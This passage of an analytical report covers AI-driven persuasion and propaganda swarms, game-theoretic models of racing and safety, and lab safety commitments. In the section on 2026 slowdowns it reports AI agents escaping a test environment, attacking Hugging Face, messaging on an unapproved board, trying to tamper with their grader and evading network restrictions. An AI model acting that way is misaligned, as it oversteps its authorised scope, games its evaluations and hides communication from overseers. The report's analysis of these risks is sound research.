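The participants were also paid volunteers who read long messages about policy with nobody arguing the other side. A campaign has to find people willing to do that in their own time, and its opponents can use the same models. Even people whose opinions shift may not change their vote. If 5 per cent of voters had such a conversation and 2 per cent of those voted differently because of it, one voter in a thousand would have changed their vote, which could decide a very close election but not most others.

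Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass persuasion, how many people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. This is the main argument of sceptics, who think limited attention and distribution will keep the harm small.

### Swarms and the operations seen so far

AI might overcome the problem of distribution by producing fake supporters as well as the message. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which Bostrom co-wrote and *Science* published in 2026, describes a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards a shared goal across several platforms, vary their tone, and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. They could join many communities and make a fringe opinion look popular. This could work even if no single message was very convincing,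 because people often take their cue from what others around them seem to believe. Swarms could also harass journalists until they withdrew, or fill the web with false articles that later AI models would learn from.

The threat from AI swarms is still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) reports no clear evidence, as of October 2026, of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. An older operation run by people gives sceptics some support. In 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of what Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. But the agency also aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure.

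Developers' reports on the propagandists they catch mostly describe operations with small audiences. The reports often use the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, an operation stays on one platform and doesn't reach real communities.

- **Chinese campaigns against American technology policy.** Operators posed as ordinary Americans worried about data centres and electricity bills, among other things. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts the activity in Category One, with little or no engagement for most posts.
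- **A Russian-run campaign for a supposed think tank.** The institute's website claimed famous experts and carried copied research. Typical posts had few views, though the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).
- **A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters.** It ran about a thousand fake accounts and a fake news site. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) rates it Category Two, with no evidence that it broke into real communities. The operators' own dashboard showed millions of views for one politician, which Anthropic could not verify.

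OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the sceptics their best evidence. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular.

These reports probably miss some successful operations, because a developer can't watch people who run a model on their own computers. The same OpenAI report describes a Chinese programme that relied partly on locally run Chinese models and had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

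Propagandists can also reach an audience through other people's accounts or by paying for advertisements. In October 2026, a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516 posted two fake videos about a US Senate candidate from an account with few followers. About 12 hours later, three large accounts shared one of them. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that one of the videos had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. Domestic campaigns pay for distribution. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports a count of 220 political advertisements made with AI, worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Much of this content did not disclose the use of AI. The views and spending show that distribution is a weaker barrier for people with money or well-known allies, though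 they don't show that anyone changed their mind.

### What a longer lead could still delay

A longer lead can't remove capabilities that attackers already have, and the adaptation buffer for writing false stories is already over. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved the company's strongest models. One operator in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 300 false stories, rotating through 29 accounts to avoid detection.

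Defenders may still have a buffer against swarms, since open-weight models may lack the planning and memory needed to run thousands of convincing characters for months. Keeping the best models closed also helps investigators, as long as propagandists want to use those models. OpenAI found the Russian campaign because its operators had used ChatGPT to write social media posts, although they had built most of the website without it. As open-weight models improve, careful operators have less reason to risk detection by using closed ones.

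### Why the defences spread slowly

Most tools for protecting public information exist in some form, so the time required depends mainly on how long platforms, governments and users take to adopt them.

**Detection** tools can look for AI-made content or for accounts that act together. On a large social network, even a small error rate can affect many real people. Suppose 1 million of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the real ones. It flags 900,000 fake accounts and 990,000 real people. A stricter threshold would flag fewer real people but miss more fakes. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to imitate genuine grassroots movements, so they want detection to make attacks more expensive and don't expect it to stop them all. They also point out that fake accounts inflate the activity figures on which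 platforms earn money, giving platforms a reason not to look very hard.

Provenance standards such as C2PA attach to an image or video a signed record of its origin and edits. The record is useful only if everyone who handles the file cooperates. If half of all cameras and editing programs add the record, half of the platforms keep it, and half of the viewers check it, it helps with one view in eight. Until nearly all genuine pictures carry a record, a missing one is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. Labels may not help much either, because studies haven't found that marking a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

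Identity checks could make it expensive to run thousands of fake people. But millions of internet users have no identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove that they are human without revealing their names, and repeating the checks to guard against hijacking. Platforms would have to persuade or require users to complete these checks.

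**Corrections** have to arrive within hours. Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). The head of Reality Defender says in Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* that these notes can't keep up. His company sells detection software, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but a note that took a day to appear would have come after the first 857,000 views of the Storm-1516 video.

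**AI fact-checking** is faster. In the 2025 persuasion study, a model with web search rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Platforms could use a similar system now, but they would have to show the results to people who hadn't asked for them, and those people would have to trust the checker.

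Politicians may not want to hurry any of this, since many of them use the same techniques. A Republican campaign committee made a realistic video of Senate candidate James Talarico reading his old posts and labeled it "AI generated" in small type in a corner. No federal rule restricts AI in political messages.

Adoption time can greatly affect the safety margin. Suppose closed models can run a swarm 6 months before attackers can download a model that does the same, and platforms need 24 months to bring good defences into general use. The safety margin is 6 − 24 = −18 months. Doubling the 6-month buffer would improve the margin to −12 months, while halving the adoption time would improve it to −6 months.

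### When the leader is the threat

The companies that build the best chatbots already have the audience that propagandists lack. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that these conversations can shift their views. If a chatbot reached half of the voters in the earlier example instead of 5 per cent, one voter in a hundred would change sides. Regular conversations might also keep the effect from fading, though nobody has tested this.

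A developer could use this influence without spreading any falsehoods, by choosing which positions its models argue for and how well. Even if every campaign had equal access to the same chatbot, the supplier could favor one of them. People close to the leading companies also have political interests. According to The Standard, a political group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly spent $8 million against a New York politician who had sponsored an AI safety law. That was conventional campaign spending, but it shows a motive to influence elections.

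A state that led in persuasion could do the same to its own citizens, or use tools meant to counter foreign propaganda against its critics. The Trump administration has already released scores of AI-made videos, some disparaging protesters. It published them openly, so people can at least judge the source.

A larger lead can make public information less safe. If several companies offer equally good chatbots, users can compare their answers and leave one that seems biased. If one company is far ahead, users lose more by switching, and outsiders may have no comparable system to help them study its influence. This danger has to be weighed against the chance that a less careful or more repressive rival would lead instead. Accuracy also depends heavily on the developer. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

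Schroeder and colleagues want developers to submit their models to standard tests of persuasion. Testers could check whether a model argues equally well for opposing parties and whether it stays accurate when persuading someone. They would also need access to unreleased versions, because a new round of post-training can make a model much more persuasive without changing its size.

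## Predicting whether a leader will spend its lead on safety

A company that is far ahead can spend its lead on safety, but it can also use it to make more money, gain influence or get even further ahead. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice mathematically. They assume that each developer knows what it wants and expects its rivals to act in their own interest, then calculate how cautious the developers will be. Their results differ a good deal, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the trailing developer can do.

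### How large a lead a careful leader needs

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which each team makes a single choice, how much capability to give up for safety. A team's safety level s runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

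A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. The amount of safety the leader can afford follows in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level just below s − D.
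2. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
4. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes only 20 per cent of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.5, it takes full precautions and there is no risk. At the smaller lead, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the follower's is 0.1. If the follower could credibly promise not to undercut the leader on safety, the leader would take full precautions and their expected payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

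D is the lead divided by the time that full precautions take. If they take 12 months and the leader is 7 months ahead, D is 7/12, or about 0.58. The safety margin is 7 − 12 = −5 months, but if e is 0.5, the leader can still take all 12 months of precautions. To overtake it, a follower would have to skip 58 per cent of its own precautions, and it would rather lose than run that risk. If e is 1, the leader can take only 58 per cent of the precautions, which leaves a 42 per cent chance of disaster. In this model, the leader can take full precautions if its lead is at least e times the months they take.

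This is more hopeful than the simple account in months because it assumes the follower also fears a disaster. A follower that thinks precautions are unnecessary will skip them all, and the leader can then spend no more than its 7 months, just as if e were 1.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compare teams that know everyone's capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that don't know even their own. A team can be in the last group even if it knows its staff and budget very well, because it may not know how hard the AI will be to build.

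The table applies their formulas to capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. Full precautions subtract 1 from a team's capability. The table gives the chance of disaster in equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
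| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes this race more dangerous. If two teams know they are close, each knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, whereas the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that knows nothing. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

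These results depend on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let chance affect who wins. For most parameter values they try, the race is at least as dangerous when small advantages are more decisive, because skipping precautions then increases a team's chance of winning by more.

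When luck matters more, public knowledge of teams' capabilities often makes the race safer. Teams that learn they are close still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. If capabilities are private, a team that is far behind doesn't know it and keeps taking risks. Emery and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. AI development in 2026 is closer to their public case, since benchmarks show roughly where each developer stands, except for unreleased models.

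They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the losers, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions. Each team also has reason to rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own. A leader that spends its whole lead on safety achieves less in such a race, because the follower's system may still cause a disaster.

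### Whether a close race is always worse

The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a longer lead sometimes makes things worse, which the formula s = D/e rules out. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. Luck affects their progress, so the state that is behind may catch up or overtake the other. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a powerful version that it understands poorly, or deploy a weaker and safer version. Deploying the powerful version makes the state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

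A follower waits if it is so far behind that even a gamble is unlikely to win, or if it doesn't much mind losing. In both cases, the shared risk rises if it catches up. But a follower that strongly wants to avoid losing, and is close enough for a gamble to work, will deploy a version it doesn't understand. If that follower draws level, it no longer needs to gamble, and the risk falls. The leader may also deploy early to prevent the follower from gambling first.

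Stafford and colleagues disagree with Armstrong and colleagues because they make different assumptions about what the follower can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, the leader always cuts its own safety just enough to make undercutting pointless, so the follower never wins and only the size of the gap matters. Stafford and colleagues let the follower act before the leader has finished waiting. The model of two states by Roussel and colleagues, discussed earlier, supports Stafford and colleagues on this point, because its follower is also less willing than the leader to pause.

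China is five to eight months behind and has much less computing power. It could be in the dangerous range if its government regards an American victory as close to a catastrophe. Widening the American lead might then increase the risk at first, by giving China more reason to gamble, and reduce it only once China was too far behind for a gamble to work. Nobody knows how far behind that is. Greater enmity never reduces the risk in this model or in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

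Stafford and colleagues also find that a safer technology can make a race more dangerous, because states become willing to deploy versions they would otherwise avoid. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the danger.

Gan's model of competing companies in a takeoff gives an idea of the size of this effect. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies didn't change speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies respond by putting more computing power into capabilities, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Across his cases, faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain, so on these figures better safety research is still well worth having.

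### A leader that stops and waits

A leader might also slow down because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to.

Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and their progress determines a *safety threshold*. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a risk of disaster that may grow with the leader's distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. During a pause above the threshold, the state risk from existing systems remains until safety catches up.

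A company's profit grows at rate a for each month of its own full-speed progress and shrinks at rate b for each month of its rival's, with a larger than b. It discounts future profits at rate r. Suppose the companies are level on the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. The present value of profits that grow steadily is 1/(r − growth rate), and a hazard works like extra discounting. Per unit of current profit, the two courses are therefore worth:

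both race for ever: 1 / (r + λ − (a − b))

both stay on the threshold: 1 / (r − g(a − b))

Staying on the threshold is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b). If the hazard is lower, either company would race, whatever the other did.

The other cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race no matter what. Each month the leader stays on the threshold instead of racing, it avoids a hazard of λ but loses (1 − g)a of profit growth. If λ exceeds (1 − g)a, the leader slows down even though its rival doesn't, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

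For example, let a be 3 per cent a month and b 2 per cent. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.5 per cent a month if safety advances at half speed, and 0.2 and 0.6 per cent at four-fifths speed.

| Hazard above the threshold, per month | Safety at half speed | Safety at four-fifths speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Racing only | Racing only |
| 0.3% | Racing only | Both |
| 1% | Both | Pacing only |
| 2% | Pacing only | Pacing only |

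Faster safety research lets companies advance further without danger and makes them more willing to pace themselves. But it can't always rule out a race. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as companies can.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races to catch up. A leader on the threshold advances only as fast as safety does, and a leader above it may pause. Once the two are level, they pace together. The leader accepts losing its whole lead because the follower will then stop pushing the frontier.

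In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples between the cutoffs, slowing down leads to permanent safety if the rival also slows down once it catches up. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down is worth about 1.5 per cent less to the leader than racing from the start. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do months later.

A slowdown is also easier to start before capabilities are far ahead of safety, because a company may not be willing to wait long enough for safety to catch up. With the profit figures above, safety at half speed, a hazard of 1 per cent a month and a discount rate of 2 per cent a month, two level companies would pause for up to about 23 months while safety caught up. If the frontier were so far above the threshold that catching up took longer, they would keep racing and accept the danger.

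In Fudenberg and Koh's model the safest state is a tie, which is almost the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues conclude. Armstrong's teams choose once and compete for a single prize, so a close rival can only be a threat. Fudenberg and Koh's companies instead earn profits for as long as they survive and keep watching each other, so each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. A tie can also lead to an endless race, and between the cutoffs the model doesn't determine whether tied companies will hold back or race.

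### Why hidden progress undermines pacing

Two companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other racing. The threat is weaker if progress stays hidden. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag, and its rival sees them only then. A company that cheats can race for the whole lag before its rival responds. If safety advances at half the speed of capabilities in a race, the cheater gains half a month of progress for every month of lag. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap.

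Their condition sets the longest lag at which pacing survives. With the same profit figures and discount rate, that lag is about 7 months for a hazard of 0.6 per cent a month, 14 months for 0.7 per cent and 40 months for 1 per cent. Above 1.5 per cent, pacing survives any lag, because racing is too dangerous for a company even if its rivals never respond.

In this example, the six weeks for which Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to itself would matter only if the hazard were just above the lower cutoff of 0.5 per cent. If takeoff doubled the value of a month of full-speed work, both cutoffs would also double, to 1 and 3 per cent, and a hazard of 0.6 per cent could no longer support pacing at all.

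In the model with the lag, a system brings neither profit nor danger until a company deploys it, so the model leaves out the chance that the company loses control of a system it is using internally. Evaluators who work inside companies could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies themselves may benefit from committing to let them in.

The economists' earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies companies that cannot restart once they stop. It assumes that the only risk is step risk, which comes from developing more capable systems, so the danger ends when both companies stop. Even if each company sees immediately when the other stops, both go too far. In the version with steady profit growth, both stop only when the monthly hazard reaches *a*, the profit growth that a company gets from one more month of its own progress.

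Suppose a is again 3 per cent and b 2 per cent, and the hazard starts at 0.5 per cent a month and grows at 10 per cent a month. The companies stop after about 18 months, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster by then. If they could commit to stopping together at the best date for both, they would stop when the hazard reached a − b, after about 7 months, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Rivalry alone accounts for the extra 11 months, since the companies in this version have perfect information and behave rationally.

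Slow detection can make things much worse, because a company that stops loses ground until its rival notices. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But the delay may have to be very long. With the same a and b, a discount rate of 2 per cent a month and a constant hazard of 4 per cent, it would have to average more than 50 months.

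Distrust is a more practical obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh let each company suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. With the same figures, if news takes an average of three months to arrive, a company benefits from stopping first only if it thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that its rival will respond rationally. That threshold rises to 52 per cent if news takes an average of 20 months.

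However, when companies plan to stop on an agreed date, faster news can make each more tempted to wait until it sees the other stop, because it loses less by waiting. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore make the plan fail, until monitoring is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

This problem differs from the one Armstrong and colleagues found with information. In their model, a team that knows its rival's position can work out how much safety it has to sacrifice, and nobody can respond afterwards. When companies have time to respond to each other, each needs to see what the other is doing, so the case for secrecy is weak. It may be stronger in a short race that one breakthrough decides.

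### Three companies in a takeoff

Gan roughly estimates how much competition speeds up a takeoff. In the model, three equal companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize. A 12-month head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so arriving first helps a lot but doesn't guarantee a win.

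In his main case, each company puts half of its computing power into capability research, takeoff takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If all three companies followed a single rule chosen to maximise their combined expected value, takeoff would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

The difference comes from what another month of delay is worth. At the racing speed, a month's delay by all three companies would reduce the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. A single company that delays by a month removes only about a third of that, or 2.75 points. It also takes losses equivalent to 0.25 points from receiving its profits a month later and 2.5 points from a worse chance of the prize. These losses cancel the benefit, so it has no reason to slow further. A common rule doesn't change any company's chance of the prize, so the only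 loss from a month's delay is the 0.25 points from later profits. The rule therefore keeps slowing everyone down until another month would remove no more than 0.25 points of hazard.

Most of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. If the prize went to a company at random, regardless of when it finished, the companies would slow down enough to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction a common rule achieves.

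But if each company first had to count the danger its research poses to all three, the chance would fall to 33 per cent with the contest still in place, and the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the difference. Because the two forces reinforce each other, neither figure is the right one, and Gan also gives their average, 65 per cent. That average falls to 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

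One careful company can't do much by itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research shares from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This 18-point fall is 27 per cent of the fall under a common rule. Most of it comes from the careful company's own systems being safer, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if the rivals hadn't slowed down. The limited effect of one company slowing alone is also why Gan expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that sets no limit on how fast companies develop, to have little effect on speed.

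Companies would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But the model leaves out the fact that foreign rivals would get the findings too.

Foreign rivals also limit what a common rule could achieve. Lengthening takeoff from 18 to 69 months would add 51 months, several times longer than any estimate of the American lead over China in 2026. If a rule could add at most 12 months, the best rule would lengthen takeoff to 30 months and leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. Ending the race between American companies would therefore remove less than half of the danger unless China also slowed down.

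These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the AI Futures Project's example, and he chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed, so the model can't confirm that companies really race that fast. The table gives some of his variations, with the other inputs as in the main case.

| Change | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff in months | Chance of catastrophe |
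|---|---|---|---|
| None (three companies) | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four companies | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| A head start helps half as much | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| A head start helps twice as much | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

In every row the companies go much faster than they would under a common rule, so that conclusion is more reliable than the exact numbers. But the calibration fails if takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because no strength of contest would then lead companies to choose the 50 per cent share.

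All three companies in Gan's model also start from the same position and can't change speed when one pulls ahead. The model therefore explains why equal rivals rush, but it can't predict what a company with a real lead would do.

### What no model can show

Nobody can work out from these models how dangerous a leader believes its systems to be. In the example with the safety threshold at half speed, executives who put the hazard at 0.4 per cent a month would race, while those who put it at 1.6 per cent would slow down even if their rival didn't. Well-informed people's estimates of the hazard differ by much more than a factor of four. A leader's beliefs about the risk may therefore predict its behaviour better than the length of its lead does.

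The models also don't show whether a company or a state behaves like one person with settled aims. A chief executive who wants to slow down may face investors who want revenue, and a government's attitude to its rival can change after an election. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as lost profit. Companies that also cared about harm to others would pace themselves more readily, but no equation can establish how much a particular company cares.

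The Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt the formula s = D/e, which predicts that a team will take every precaution once its rivals have dropped out. According to Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery and colleagues cite, the project continued to take unnecessary risks after it lost its German rival. But this is a single wartime case, and an AI company might behave differently.

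## Holding competing companies to safety work and a slower pace

The models can't show how worried a company's executives are, but the companies have given some evidence. They have written down what they would do in a race, and in 2026 two of them paused part of their work after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. These promises and pauses don't bind other companies, so Amodei and others now propose industry-wide rules.

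### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values and chances were good enough. In April 2026 it published new principles that don't mention stepping aside, according to Euronews (2026).

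OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to loosen its own safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this provision may not last.

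Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, made the promise to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

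| Promise | What has to be true of rivals | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to success | Stops competing and helps the rival |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own safeguards, but keeps them stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, when ahead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delays until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
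| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delays until it matches their precautions |

When Anthropic is ahead, its promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence, but it can end the delay by changing its mind about the lead. Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or "significant".

The promise also covers only very capable models. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic sets the threshold at a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or at a doubling in the speed of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. By then takeoff has more or less begun, and the same capability gap corresponds to fewer months. Since April, Anthropic has also stated in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing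 so.

An Anthropic insider who pushed for the February change defends it in the forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*. The insider argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy if rivals made no similar commitments, but accepts that the company had given the impression of binding itself. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replies that the old text was clearly unconditional and that the change is massive. The commenter has the better reading of the old text, but the episode also shows that an unconditional promise is worth little when the company that made it can rewrite it.

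### When nobody thinks it is ahead

Leading companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Suppose Anthropic took "clear evidence" to mean 90 per cent confidence that its nearest competitor was at least three months behind, and could estimate its lead with a standard error of two months. It would have to measure a lead of about 5.6 months (3 + 1.28 × 2) before its promise applied. In early 2026, the lead of one American company over another was a matter of weeks.

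If Anthropic and OpenAI each think they are level with the other, Anthropic has no significant lead and OpenAI has nobody to assist. If each thinks it is behind, OpenAI's 2018 promise could in principle apply, but only if OpenAI judged Anthropic careful enough and close enough to success.

A careless third company makes matters worse. Anthropic has to match its competitors' precautions only if *all* the developers near the threshold are careful, so one careless developer ends that duty. If that developer also released a high-risk system, OpenAI could relax its safeguards too. All three companies could then keep all their promises without slowing down.

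The same promises would be more effective if an outside body could check the whole industry. If that body confirmed that every competitor near the threshold had contained the risk, Anthropic would have to match them before continuing.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, about 1,200 agents escaped their closed test environment, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal analysis by Holland & Knight. Roughly 95 per cent of them ran an unreleased research model. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board and tried to tamper with the system that graded them.

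OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Both leading companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI describes its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's wider pause in September, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model.

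| Slowdown | Trigger | Length | What rivals did around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
| Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Security incidents, including its models' breaches of three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
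| OpenAI stopped other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got round network restrictions on 20 September | Open-ended, until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | The planned October release did not go ahead | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |

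The Associated Press gives a different trigger for the September pause, namely that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

The two-week pause seems to have set OpenAI back very little. Two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points on Epoch's index, too small a difference to separate two models. OpenAI still began releasing Astra on 3 September, and four days later Artificial Analysis rated it level with Anthropic's best model. Anthropic had moved ahead by the end of the month with Opus 5.5, but the pause can't be the reason, because Anthropic launched that model two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. The open-ended pause and the shelved release are better tests of how much restraint sets a company back, because they stopped much more of OpenAI's work.

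These cases are less informative about a slowdown for alignment research. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and two weeks is 4 per cent of a year. The companies also stopped after something had gone wrong, which is easier to justify to investors than stopping because of a forecast. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

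### What makes companies cooperate

A company is more willing to hold back if it expects others to do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all then at OpenAI, name five factors that favour cooperation:

- Developers trust each other (t is the chance that a rival also cooperates).
- Cooperation brings everyone a large gain (U).
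- A company loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't (E).
- A company gains little by exploiting a rival's restraint (A).
- Everyone loses a great deal if nobody cooperates (D).

The five can be combined into one condition. Cooperating is the better choice if

t(U − A) > (1 − t)(E − D)

With U at 10, A at 8, E at 6 and D at 2, a company needs to be at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate. If inspectors could cut the gain from cheating (A) from 8 to 4, 40 per cent would be enough. If a short pause cut the loss from cooperating alone (E) from 6 to 3, the company would need 33 per cent. An incident like the Hugging Face attack also lowers the threshold if it convinces executives that the loss from joint failure (D) is larger than they thought. But if cheating brings a larger gain than cooperating (A > U) and cooperating alone is worse than joint failure (E > D), no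 amount of trust is enough.

Askell and colleagues argue that the problem may be smaller than it looks. Companies that enter a market late can often use the first company's research, so being first isn't always worth much. Customers and courts also punish unsafe products, although these pressures are probably weaker for AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is.

### Evaluators inside the companies

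The first step in Amodei's plan would reduce the gain from cheating by making it easier to detect. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including how it trains them. Anthropic has committed to this step, and Altman announced that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, according to Romero.

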